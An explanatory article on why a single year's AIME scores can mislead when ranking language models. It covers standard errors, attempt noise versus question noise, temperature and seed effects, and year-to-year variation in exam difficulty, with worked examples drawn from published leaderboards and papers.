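# Why one year's exam scores can mislead when comparing AI models: small samples, chance and significance tests

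## What does a model's score on a yearly exam measure?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often test them with exams written for people. Mathematics competitions are popular because their questions have definite answers and the organisers write new ones every year. The best-known example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 questions a year. Developers and independent testers give a model the questions and publish the percentage it answers correctly, usually in a table that ranks models. That percentage depends on how good the model is at mathematics, which 30 questions the examiners happened to set, and some luck in answering them.

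A few answers can separate two places on a leaderboard. On the *AIME* leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI last updated in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 98.13% and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 is second with 96.88%. Vals AI gave each model the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025 eight times, so each percentage is based on 480 answers. Gemini got 471 right and GPT 5.2 got 465. Because each question was asked eight times, one question that Gemini usually solves and GPT 5.2 usually misses could account for the whole six-answer gap. The models in second to seventh place are within three answers of each other. Gemini 3 Pro ranks above GPT 5.4 by 0.01 percentage points, but one answer is worth 0.21 points, so their order presumably comes from rounding.

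Whether six answers matter depends on what the score is for. A student's AIME score counts towards an invitation to the next competition, regardless of how the student would have done on a different exam. People read a model's score as an estimate of how it would do on other problems of the same kind, since the answers to the exam problems are public and nobody needs a model to solve them. Thirty questions give only a rough estimate.

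### The exam and how a model sits it

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as one stage in choosing the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Most students qualify through an earlier round, yet the median entrant has historically solved only four to six questions. Until 2026 there were two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, the second for students who could not make the first date. Students may take only one, but models are tested on both, so one exam year (one year's edition of the exam) supplies 30 questions. That number will probably fall, because the MAA announced in August 2026 that the 2027 AIME will have no second paper.

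Developers began using the AIME when easier tests stopped being useful. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model, that leading models did so well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, that the scores no longer distinguished them. The AIME was much harder. A program can check its whole-number answers, and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. Each year's questions are also new, so at first no model can have trained on them. Once the answers are on the web, later models can. Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark*, an April 2025 edition of the same leaderboard, called it suspicious that models did significantly better on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones.

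A tester's program sends the model one question at a time as text, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The program reads the number in the box and compares it with the official answer. An attempt is one answer to one question, and a run is one pass through all the questions. Accuracy, which papers often report as "pass@1", is the share of correct attempts, averaged over the questions.

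Some published scores are more generous because they draw on many attempts at each question. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per question, 83% when 64 attempts voted on each answer, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Only the 74% is an accuracy in the sense above. Even accuracy figures can differ within one source. The same announcement gives the older GPT-4o 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix, a difference of less than one question in 30.

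A score also depends on the tester's set-up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults found while running MathArena, a public platform that tests models on mathematics. The words "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and its score rose significantly after the team removed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box that the grading program reads, so its answers could not be graded until the team added a follow-up request. Faults like these shift a score in one direction however many questions the exam has, and error bars don't show the shift.

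### From 12% to the ceiling

When OpenAI adopted the exam, the differences between models were large. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o scored 12% and o1 scored 74%. That 62-point gap is nearly 19 questions out of 30, and no one needed a statistical test to see which model was better. By April 2025, the best score on Vals AI's 60 questions was 86.5%, from OpenAI's o3 Mini, and Vals AI still thought models had room to improve on the exam.

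Most of that room disappeared within the year. The research group Epoch AI sorted the 2025 questions by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95% on every level up to question 13 of each paper. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score on the remaining four questions, two from each paper. It scored 69% and solved each of them at least once in four attempts. By then, the best models differed mainly on about four of the AIME's 30 questions.

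In 2026 the leading models came close to full marks on the AIME. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and a similar student contest, HMMT, and Dekoninck and colleagues retired both from MathArena's active tests because they no longer separated the best models. Vals AI stopped running its AIME test on new releases for the same reason. Developers still quote AIME scores. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) presents the company's new model as the best of eight on AIME 2026, with 97.1% against 96.7% for the runner-up, DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Each model attempted each of the 30 questions eight times, so the scores correspond to 233 and 232 right answers out of 240, a difference of one.

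AI testers use other yearly contests for the same purpose, and many have even fewer problems. The table lists the number of problems testers use from each contest, and the number in two sets that MathArena assembled from the hardest problems of 2025 competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Form of answer | One question's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (US high school, both papers) | 30 | Whole number | 3.3 points |
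| HMMT February 2026 (Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) | 33 | Short final answer | 3.0 points |
| Putnam (North American undergraduates) | 12 | Written proof | 8.3 points |
| USAMO (USA Mathematical Olympiad) | 6 | Written proof | 16.7 points |
| IMO (International Mathematical Olympiad) | 6 | Written proof | 16.7 points |
| MathArena Apex | 12 | Short final answer | 8.3 points |
| MathArena Apex Shortlist | 48 | Short final answer | 2.1 points |

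Dekoninck and colleagues say that proof contests are too small to compare one model reliably with another, though they can track the field's progress. Grading proofs adds further uncertainty, because a judge has to decide how many partial marks each one earns. On USAMO 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as sole judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, while the human-reviewed grade was 47.0%.

Apex avoids the grading problem, but it has no more questions than the Putnam. To build it, the MathArena team looked for problems that four strong models of August 2025 each failed on all four attempts. At a late stage, the team threw out half of its 24 candidates because the questions were faulty. The remaining 12 restored the gaps between models. SK Telecom reports 45.8% for its new model, 28.1% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 1.0% for its own previous model. With eight attempts per question, that last figure is a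 single right answer out of 96. The jump from 1.0% to 45.8% is hard to explain by luck. The 17.7-point gap between the new model and DeepSeek's equals only about two questions, so it is less decisive than it looks.

Apex has also become much less useful for comparing the best models, as the top score has reached 80%. MathArena has retired it and now relies on questions drawn from recent research papers. Its main final-answer test, ArXivMath, has 157 questions in active use, about five times as many as one year's AIME.

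### How far off can a score be?

Suppose a model answers one year's 30 AIME questions once each and gets 24 right, or 80%. That score is an estimate of the model's true accuracy, which is the average it would get over an unlimited number of exams of the same kind and difficulty. The score on any one exam will be somewhat above or below the true accuracy, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference.

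For a simple percentage, the standard error follows from a short argument. Count each question as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and call the true accuracy *p*. A right answer lies 1 − *p* above the average and turns up with probability *p*. A wrong answer lies *p* below the average and turns up with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, works out at *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root turns squared distances back into ordinary ones:

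standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

We don't know the true *p*, so we estimate the standard error using the measured score. For 24 right answers out of 30, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = √0.00533 = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points.

A 95% interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. The simplest method goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For a score of 80%, that is about 14 points, so the interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be one that would earn anywhere from 20 to 28 right answers on a typical AIME. The interval is rough because the method is unreliable with so few questions, especially when the score is close to 0 or 100%.

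The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. For the AIME, that means four years of exams. The error is largest for a model that scores 50%, at 9.1 points on 30 questions and 14.4 points on a 12-question test like Apex.

Some testers publish standard errors next to the scores. Inspect Evals is a collection of AI tests that run on Inspect, software maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2025* (2025) page lists an accuracy of 26.67% with a standard error of 8.21 points for OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, and 10.00% with 5.57 points for GPT-4o mini. The formula above gives slightly smaller standard errors, 8.07 and 5.48, but replacing 30 with 29 under the square root gives the published ones. Statisticians often make this correction because estimating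 the accuracy from the same 30 answers makes their scatter look slightly smaller than it is. The corrected formula also fits the two standard errors on the *AIME 2026* (2026) page, 7.9 points for a score of 76.67% and 9.1 points for 40.00%.

Those 2025 results can illustrate a significance test. GPT-4.1 nano got eight questions right and GPT-4o mini got three, a gap of almost 17 points. The test starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the two models are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Together the models got 11 of 60 answers right, so we can use 18.3% as the true accuracy of both. If each model answers 30 questions independently of the other, the probability of a gap of five or more questions in either direction is about 13%, which is the p-value. Researchers conventionally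 call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%, so this gap is not significant, even though it may look large on a leaderboard. The calculation is crude because it ignores that both models answered the same questions, which a question-by-question comparison would take into account.

A p-value of 13% does not mean there is a 13% chance that the models are equally good. A p-value above 5% does not show that they are equal either, since the exam may have been too short to reveal a difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% each take one year's AIME once, a test that treats their answers as unrelated will detect the difference less than a fifth of the time.

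The same formula can give a rough standard error for the scores in Vals AI's table, but the result depends on whether *n* counts attempts or questions. For Gemini's 98.13%, the standard error is 0.6 points if *n* is the 480 attempts and nearly 1.8 points if *n* is the 60 questions. The larger figure exceeds the 1.25-point gap between first and second place. The right figure lies somewhere between the two, because a second attempt at a question the model has already answered adds some information, but less than a new question would.

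## Why does the same model get different scores?

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally picks each one partly at random. Two attempts at the same question can follow different reasoning to different answers, so a model that takes the AIME twice will often get two different scores. This variation is called attempt noise. The score also depends on which questions are on the exam, and would have been different with 30 other problems of the same kind. This is called question noise. The standard error of a single run includes both, but anyone who wants a more precise score has to separate them, because asking each question more times reduces only the attempt noise.

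### How much can repeated attempts remove?

Let *x* be the probability that a model solves a particular question on one attempt. An easy question might have an *x* of 0.95 and a hard one 0.1. The model's true accuracy *p* is the average of *x* over all questions of that kind.

Two models can have the same true accuracy of 50% but differ in how much their results vary between attempts. An all-or-nothing model always solves half of all possible questions and never solves the rest, while a coin-flipping model has an even chance on every question. If each takes a 30-question exam once, both scores have a standard error of 9.1 points. If the scores are instead averaged over 16 attempts at every question, the coin-flipping model's standard error falls to a quarter of that, 2.3 points. The all-or-nothing model's standard error stays at 9.1 points, because it gets the same result on every attempt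 and its score depends only on which questions are on the exam. Real models fall between these extremes.

The law of total variance turns this into a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to AI tests. For *n* questions with *K* attempts at each:

variance of the score = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²] / *K*) / *n*

Var(*x*) is the variance of *x* from question to question, and it produces the question noise. The variance of a single attempt at one question is σ² = *x*(1 − *x*), and its average over the questions, E[σ²], produces the attempt noise. Adding questions reduces both kinds of noise, but adding attempts at each question reduces only the attempt noise.

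For a single run (*K* = 1), the formula agrees with the simpler one. Var(*x*) equals E[*x*²] − *p*², and E[σ²] equals *p* − E[*x*²], so they add up to *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), whatever the mix of easy and hard questions.

Miller considers a case where difficulty is evenly spread, so *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average of *x* is then 1/2 and the average of *x*² is 1/3, so Var(*x*) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Attempt noise therefore makes up two thirds of the variance in a single run, which is the most that repetition can remove. Two attempts per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. The table applies Miller's case to a 30-question exam, in percentage points. The squares of the two noises add up to the square of the standard error.

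| Attempts per question | Question noise | Attempt noise | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Beyond about eight attempts per question, further attempts barely reduce the standard error. With 64 attempts at each of the 30 questions, or 1,920 answers, it is still 5.4 points. Asking 90 questions once each would give a slightly smaller standard error of 5.3 points from 90 answers, if the extra questions were of the same kind and no harder.

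In practice, a tester doesn't need to know *x*. Miller recommends working out the share of correct attempts for each question, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those shares across the questions. This standard error includes both kinds of noise.

### Why not turn the randomness off?

A model's temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest probability, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against using temperature zero to get rid of attempt noise.

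Suppose a test consists of true-or-false questions and *x* is evenly spread between 0 and 1 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero the model always gives the answer it previously gave more often, so every *x* above one half becomes 1 and every *x* below it becomes 0. This removes the attempt noise but raises Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4. For a single run, the total is 1/4 at either temperature. Many attempts at the normal temperature would bring the total down towards 1/12, but at temperature zero it stays at 1/4 because each new attempt repeats the last.

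Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. If *x*, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is evenly spread between 1/3 and 1, the model's accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature. At temperature zero it is 75%, because the model always gives its more frequent answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions. The test then measures something different from the accuracy users get at the normal temperature.

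Real tests show the same shift between attempt noise and question noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short computer programs. Attempt noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise hardly changed.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences between runs at temperature zero, even with all the random choices fixed in advance. Low temperatures can also reduce accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine small models and found that the settings that gave the steadiest scores also gave noticeably lower accuracy.

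Miller describes one way to remove attempt noise entirely. If the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the tester can read off the probability the model assigns to the right letter and use it as *x*. This doesn't work for the AIME, because a model writes pages of reasoning before it reaches a number.

### The same exam twenty times

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured attempt noise directly by giving nine models the AIME 2024 exam 20 times each. The prompt and settings stayed the same, and only the random seed (the number from which the software generates its chance choices) changed. The models were very small by commercial standards, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team did the same with 40 questions from the 2023 AMC, an easier contest that feeds into the AIME, and with MATH500, a set of 500 competition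 problems. Scores varied most on the two smaller exams, AIME and AMC.

The team reports that the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The standard deviation is the typical distance of one run's score from the average of all runs. For AIME 2024, the upper figure cannot be right if the attempts are independent. On 30 questions, chance variation between attempts is greatest for a model with a 50% chance of getting each question right, and its scores have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. For a model that averages 30%, the maximum is 8.4 points.

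The 15 points are more likely a range, the gap between a model's best and worst runs. One of the paper's captions also gives 15 points for the variation on AIME 2024, without calling it a standard deviation. In 20 runs, the best and worst scores are normally about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a 15-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. That fits the team's main results from ten runs per model, where most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points and the largest is 8.9.

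A standard deviation of 5 points is still enough to make a model look improved when it isn't. If two equally good models each take the exam once, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points and will reach 10 points in roughly one comparison in six. The developers of the Open-RS models, for example, gave further training to R1-Distill, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for R1-Distill, and none of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which was also trained from R1-Distill, scored 37.0%, and the team judged its improvement to be real.

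The team recommends running small exams at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation together. The original R1-Distill model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so averaging ten runs cuts the attempt noise to 4.8 / √10 = 1.5 points. Five runs may be too few. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Microsoft, reports 50 runs per model on AIME 2025 and warns that one set of five runs can differ from another. Over all 50 runs, the scores of the strongest Phi-4 model largely overlapped with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. They hardly overlapped with those of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the difference between those two models was much too large for attempt noise to explain.

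### Do the computer and the software matter?

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors and amounts of memory. Scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and up to 6 for the 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. The researchers averaged scores over several runs (their standard for this exam was ten) and concluded that hardware can measurably affect accuracy.

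The choice of cluster could plausibly have some effect, because processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards may then be different. But this changes individual answers much as a new seed does, and gives no obvious reason for a model to be consistently worse on one cluster. So the next step is to estimate how far apart five averages of ten runs would be by chance.

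The 7-billion-parameter model's scores have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 2.0 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages typically differ by 4.6 points, and they differ by 6 points or more about one time in five. Random variation between runs could therefore explain the 6-point difference on its own.

The 8-point difference is harder to attribute to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, chance would produce a difference that large in about one in 40 experiments. If the standard deviation is 7.7 points, as it is for the most variable of the three Open-RS models, this would happen in about one in seven. The 8 points are also the largest difference the team reports, and the largest of several results tends to overstate the typical one. These estimates assume ten runs per cluster, and with fewer runs, chance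 would produce such a difference more often.

The evidence that software affects scores is weaker. The team compared lighteval and evalchemy, two programs that put questions to a model and grade its answers, with three runs on each. R1-Distill's 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. S1.1-7B's scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points in the team's ten-run results, so two averages of three runs would differ by 4.5 points or more about 9% of the time even if the programs were equivalent. The software could still have a real effect, since such programs can differ in how they phrase the prompt and find the final answer. More runs would not remove such an effect, or the faults that the MathArena team found.

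### What a plus-or-minus figure usually leaves out

Research papers increasingly report AIME scores from repeated runs, with a "±" after the score. That figure is usually the standard deviation between runs on the same 30 questions, so it reflects how much the score varies between attempts but not how much it would vary with different questions.

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to criticise its own reasoning as it goes. To see how reliable their AIME 2024 score was, they generated 128 attempts at each question and divided them into 16 sets of eight. The sets' scores averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. This soundly measures how much a score based on eight attempts might vary, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions.

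We can estimate the missing part from the published numbers. The total variance for one attempt at one question is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.277 × 0.723 = 0.200. Attempt noise accounts for *n* × *K* × (standard deviation)² = 30 × 8 × 0.02² = 0.096 of this. The remaining 0.104 is Var(*x*), so the question noise is √(0.104 / 30), or 5.9 points, about three times the published figure. The table shows the same calculation for four other results on AIME 2024. Two are from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and two are from Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026). *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the 2026 paper, tested a small Qwen model before and after training it on its own most frequent answers.

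| Model and source | Attempts per question in each score | Mean score | Published standard deviation | Estimated question noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 1 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 1 | 52.3% | 6.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Self-critical model (Xu and colleagues) | 8 | 27.7% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
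| Qwen before training (Gkountouras and colleagues) | 32 | 33.3% | 0.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen after training (Gkountouras and colleagues) | 32 | 45.1% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The last two columns are rough, because a standard deviation from three or ten scores is itself uncertain. Wang recommends estimating attempt noise from the individual answers to each question, which uses far more of the data. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual answers. The main pattern in the table doesn't depend on precise values. As the number of attempts rises, the published figure shrinks to about a point, while the question noise stays at 6 or 7.

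For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, following the ten-run rule reduces the attempt noise from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but it reduces the full standard error only from 8.3 to 6.9 points.

Gkountouras and colleagues report both kinds of uncertainty. Their training raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 by 12.1 points. The standard error of that gain would be about 1.4 points from attempt noise alone. They also calculated a 95% interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing questions at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gain thousands of times. The interval ran from 5.3 to 19.8 points, equivalent to a standard error of nearly 4. The improvement is clear either way, but its size is much less certain than it would appear from the repeated runs alone.

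Wang finds the same omission in Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, and its developers based their confidence intervals on the variation between runs. Wang calls this incorrect because the intervals don't account for the choice of tasks.

### Which noise is larger?

In the table, the question noise of a single run is a little larger than the attempt noise for both R1-Distill models. This seems to contradict Wang's main result, first posted in December 2025 and since revised. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that attempt noise was typically larger than question noise.

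The two results are about different quantities. Wang measured the noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. If an exam happens to contain hard questions, both scores drop, so much of the question noise cancels when we subtract one from the other. Attempt noise does not cancel, because it varies independently for each model. A single model's score includes both kinds of noise in full.

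The balance between question noise and attempt noise depends on how alike the models are and how they were run. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the question noise in the difference between two finished models was typically less than half the attempt noise. Wang also compared two versions of one model that had started from the same point in training, using the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The question noise in that comparison was about a sixth of the attempt noise. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total error to about a quarter, letting a tester detect differences about a quarter as large. Attempt noise tended to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but question noise could exceed it at low temperatures, as on CRUXEval.

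Wang noticed that the values of *x* on a test usually bunch near 0 and 1, rather than spreading evenly as in Miller's example, because a model solves many questions nearly always and many others nearly never. The pattern roughly follows a Beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*. Under that distribution, Var(*x*) and E[σ²] both equal *p*(1 − *p*)/2, so each accounts for half the variance in a single run's score. More attempts can therefore remove at most half the variance, compared with two thirds in Miller's example. The estimates for AIME 2024 are broadly in line with this. Attempt noise accounts for about a third of the single-attempt variance for the smaller R1-Distill model, and just under half for the larger one and for the model of Xu and colleagues.

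We can use this rule to estimate the standard error of the Gemini score at the top of Vals AI's leaderboard, 98.13% from eight attempts at each of 60 questions. The variance is 0.0184 × (1/2 + 1/16) / 60, so the standard error is about 1.3 points. The gap between first and second place was 1.25 points. The estimate is approximate because nobody has shown that Wang's curve holds for scores this close to 100%.

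### Training the same model again

Many papers use the AIME to compare training methods, and training also involves chance. A random seed typically determines the order in which the model sees its examples and the starting values of some of the numbers that training adjusts. Two models trained by the same method with different seeds will therefore differ slightly, and occasionally a lot.

Gkountouras and colleagues repeated their training on AIME 2024 three times without changing anything. The new models scored 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%, compared with 44.6% for the original. The standard deviation of the four scores was 1.7 points. Retesting a single trained model had given a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so part of the 1.7 comes from random variation between attempts.

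*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a larger swing among models trained to reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were trying to explain why some of their training data sets seemed to work better than others. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was wider than every difference between data sets they had been interpreting. They tested the models without random token choice, so attempt noise cannot explain the range. It came mostly from logic questions, on which one model scored 36% and the other two around 55%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally goes wrong, and that the scores do not scatter evenly around an average, but three runs are too few to tell how often this happens. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, as the three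 runs suggest, confirming even their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs for each method.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing training data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*. On AIME 2024, every version of the model scored 3.3%, 6.7% or 10.0%, which is one, two or three questions out of 30. When they repeated the main comparison with five seeds, scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 varied the most among the eight tests, and the results of the competing methods overlapped. So they based their claim on the average of all eight tests, where their method scored 37.3% against 36.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for each.

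Whether an error bar should include variation between training runs depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore it, because users get those exact versions. But a claim that a training method works better should account for it, since the next person to use the method will get a different model. The error bar for that claim also needs to include question noise, because even five models trained with different seeds still answer the same 30 questions.

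### Thirty questions or a skill?

Researchers disagree about question noise for a similar reason. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) describes two quantities an evaluation might estimate. The first is the model's accuracy on the exam's own questions. A repeat of the test would use the same questions, so the differences in difficulty between them are not a source of error, and only attempt noise counts. The second is the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions that the exam represents, and then question noise counts too.

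An error bar can be ten or more times larger when a score is used to estimate accuracy on similar problems in general, rather than on the exam's own questions. Averaged over all 16 sets of attempts, the score of Xu and colleagues' model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 is 27.7%, with a standard error of 2.0 / √16 = 0.5 points. The standard error rises to about 6 points if the 27.7% is used to estimate the model's accuracy on AIME-style problems in general. The 95% interval is about 27% to 29% for the 30 questions and about 16% to 39% for AIME-style problems in general.

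Treating the questions as a fixed set is defensible, because an error bar for those questions alone doesn't need assumptions about a wider population, which are hard to check. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* takes this approach to estimate a model's accuracy on a known bank of questions from only some of them. It also suits a developer checking whether a software update has changed the score on AIME 2024, or a researcher trying to reproduce a published result.

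Wang accepts the score on a fixed set of questions as the target only in special cases. One is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to learn the list. Another is a set of important unsolved problems, where the solutions are valuable in themselves. For most tests, Wang argues, people care about the ability behind the score. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always giving the same answer to a given question, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second did better on those questions, but a model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score 5 points above or below that on a random set of 100, so the two extra correct answers are almost no evidence of which model is better.

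*Variance-adaptive confidence regions* lists comparing two models on the same problems as a use of the fixed target, while Miller and Wang include question noise in such comparisons. Both choices are coherent, but they support different claims. Showing that model A did better on AIME 2026 requires only enough attempts, while showing that it is better at competition mathematics also requires enough questions. Rankings are usually read as the second kind of claim, so an error bar that leaves out question noise is too short for them.

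The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to make testers say which of two kinds of accuracy they are claiming. Its report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to a summary in the trade publication Executive Gov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions and the second is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST's overview of the report plots separate estimates for each.

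Even on the population view, AIME questions are not a random sample. The examiners write each paper to run from fairly easy problems to very hard ones, so the mix of difficulty is partly the same every year. Var(*x*) counts that planned spread as chance, so the formula may overstate how much a score would change on another paper. But a whole paper can also be harder than usual. The formula treats the questions as independent and ignores this year effect, which would make scores vary more than it predicts. Thirty questions from one year cannot show which error is larger, so we need the same models' scores on exams from several years.

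## How much can scores and rankings change from one year's exam to the next?

A released model stays the same, but the AIME has new questions each year, so the model's score will change even if the two exams are equally hard. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, a 30-question score has a standard deviation of 5.3 points after averaging over enough attempts to remove the noise between them. The variances of independent scores add when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference between two years' scores has a standard deviation of √(5.3² + 5.3²) = 7.5 points. In 95% of cases, the difference will be smaller than 1.96 × 7.5, or about 15 points.

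An unchanged model could therefore score 70% one year and 56% the next, a drop of about four questions, from the choice of questions alone. If the tester runs each exam only once, attempt noise raises the standard deviation of each score to 9.1 points, and the two scores can plausibly differ by 25 points.

Rankings move less than scores, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to lower every model's score. This effect is stronger when the models find the same questions hard. Suppose two models' chances of solving each question have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In Miller's example, the gap between their scores on one exam then has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If one model is truly 3 points better, it will still score lower on 28% of exams, and exams from two different years will rank the models in opposite orders 41% of the time. If the true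 difference is 10 points, this will happen only about 6% of the time.

### Harder and easier years

These figures leave out the year effect. An exam may be harder than usual, or have more questions of a kind that models find difficult, which adds a further term to the score:

score = true accuracy + year effect + question noise + attempt noise

We can't tell how large the year effect is from one year's exam. If a model scores 60%, its true accuracy may be 60% and the exam ordinary, or its true accuracy may be 66% and the exam 6 points harder than usual. If the harder exam lowers the model's chances equally on all 30 questions, the differences between questions stay the same, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the results. A thousand more attempts would only measure the 60% more precisely, and bootstrapping doesn't help because it draws from the same 30 questions. A second exam year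 gives one difference, which mixes two year effects with the question noise of both exams. We need scores from many years to estimate the typical size of the year effect.

MAA's *10 AIME Scores*, the official statistics for 2010, shows how much two exams for the same contest can differ. About 3,600 students took AIME I and averaged 4.12 out of 15 (27.5%), while about 2,900 took AIME II and averaged 5.91 (39.4%). With so many students, luck in individual answers cannot explain a 12-percentage-point gap. The two groups may have differed in ability, because each student took only one exam. Age is not the reason, since the averages among 12th-graders alone work out to 3.9 and 5.7.

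More recent averages also vary from year to year. Students averaged 28.9% across the two papers in 2023, 37.8% in 2024, 41.3% in 2025 and 42.7% in 2026. From 2014 to 2026, the yearly average had a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

Each year had two papers, so we can estimate how much of that variation comes from a year effect, which both papers share. The differences between papers from the same year imply a standard deviation of 3.0 points per paper. If nothing else varied, the yearly averages would have a standard deviation of 3.0 / √2 = 2.1 points. Their actual standard deviation is 4.1, which leaves √(4.1² − 2.1²), or about 3.5 points, for the year effect. Variation between papers alone would produce yearly averages this scattered only about 1% of the time. However, 13 years of data are compatible with a year effect of anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The estimate also includes changes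 in which students qualified and how well they had prepared.

If models' scores also had a year effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, on top of the 5.3 points from question noise, the standard deviation of the difference between a model's scores in two years would rise from 7.5 to 9.0 points. An unchanged model's score could then plausibly move by 18 points, or two standard deviations.

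That is probably too high. For a paper of 15 questions, Miller's example implies a standard deviation of 7.5 points, but the student averages for papers of the same year varied by only 3.0. The planned mix of easy and hard questions helps keep the papers alike. A single model doesn't benefit fully from that planning because its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the average student, so its score also depends on which topics come up.

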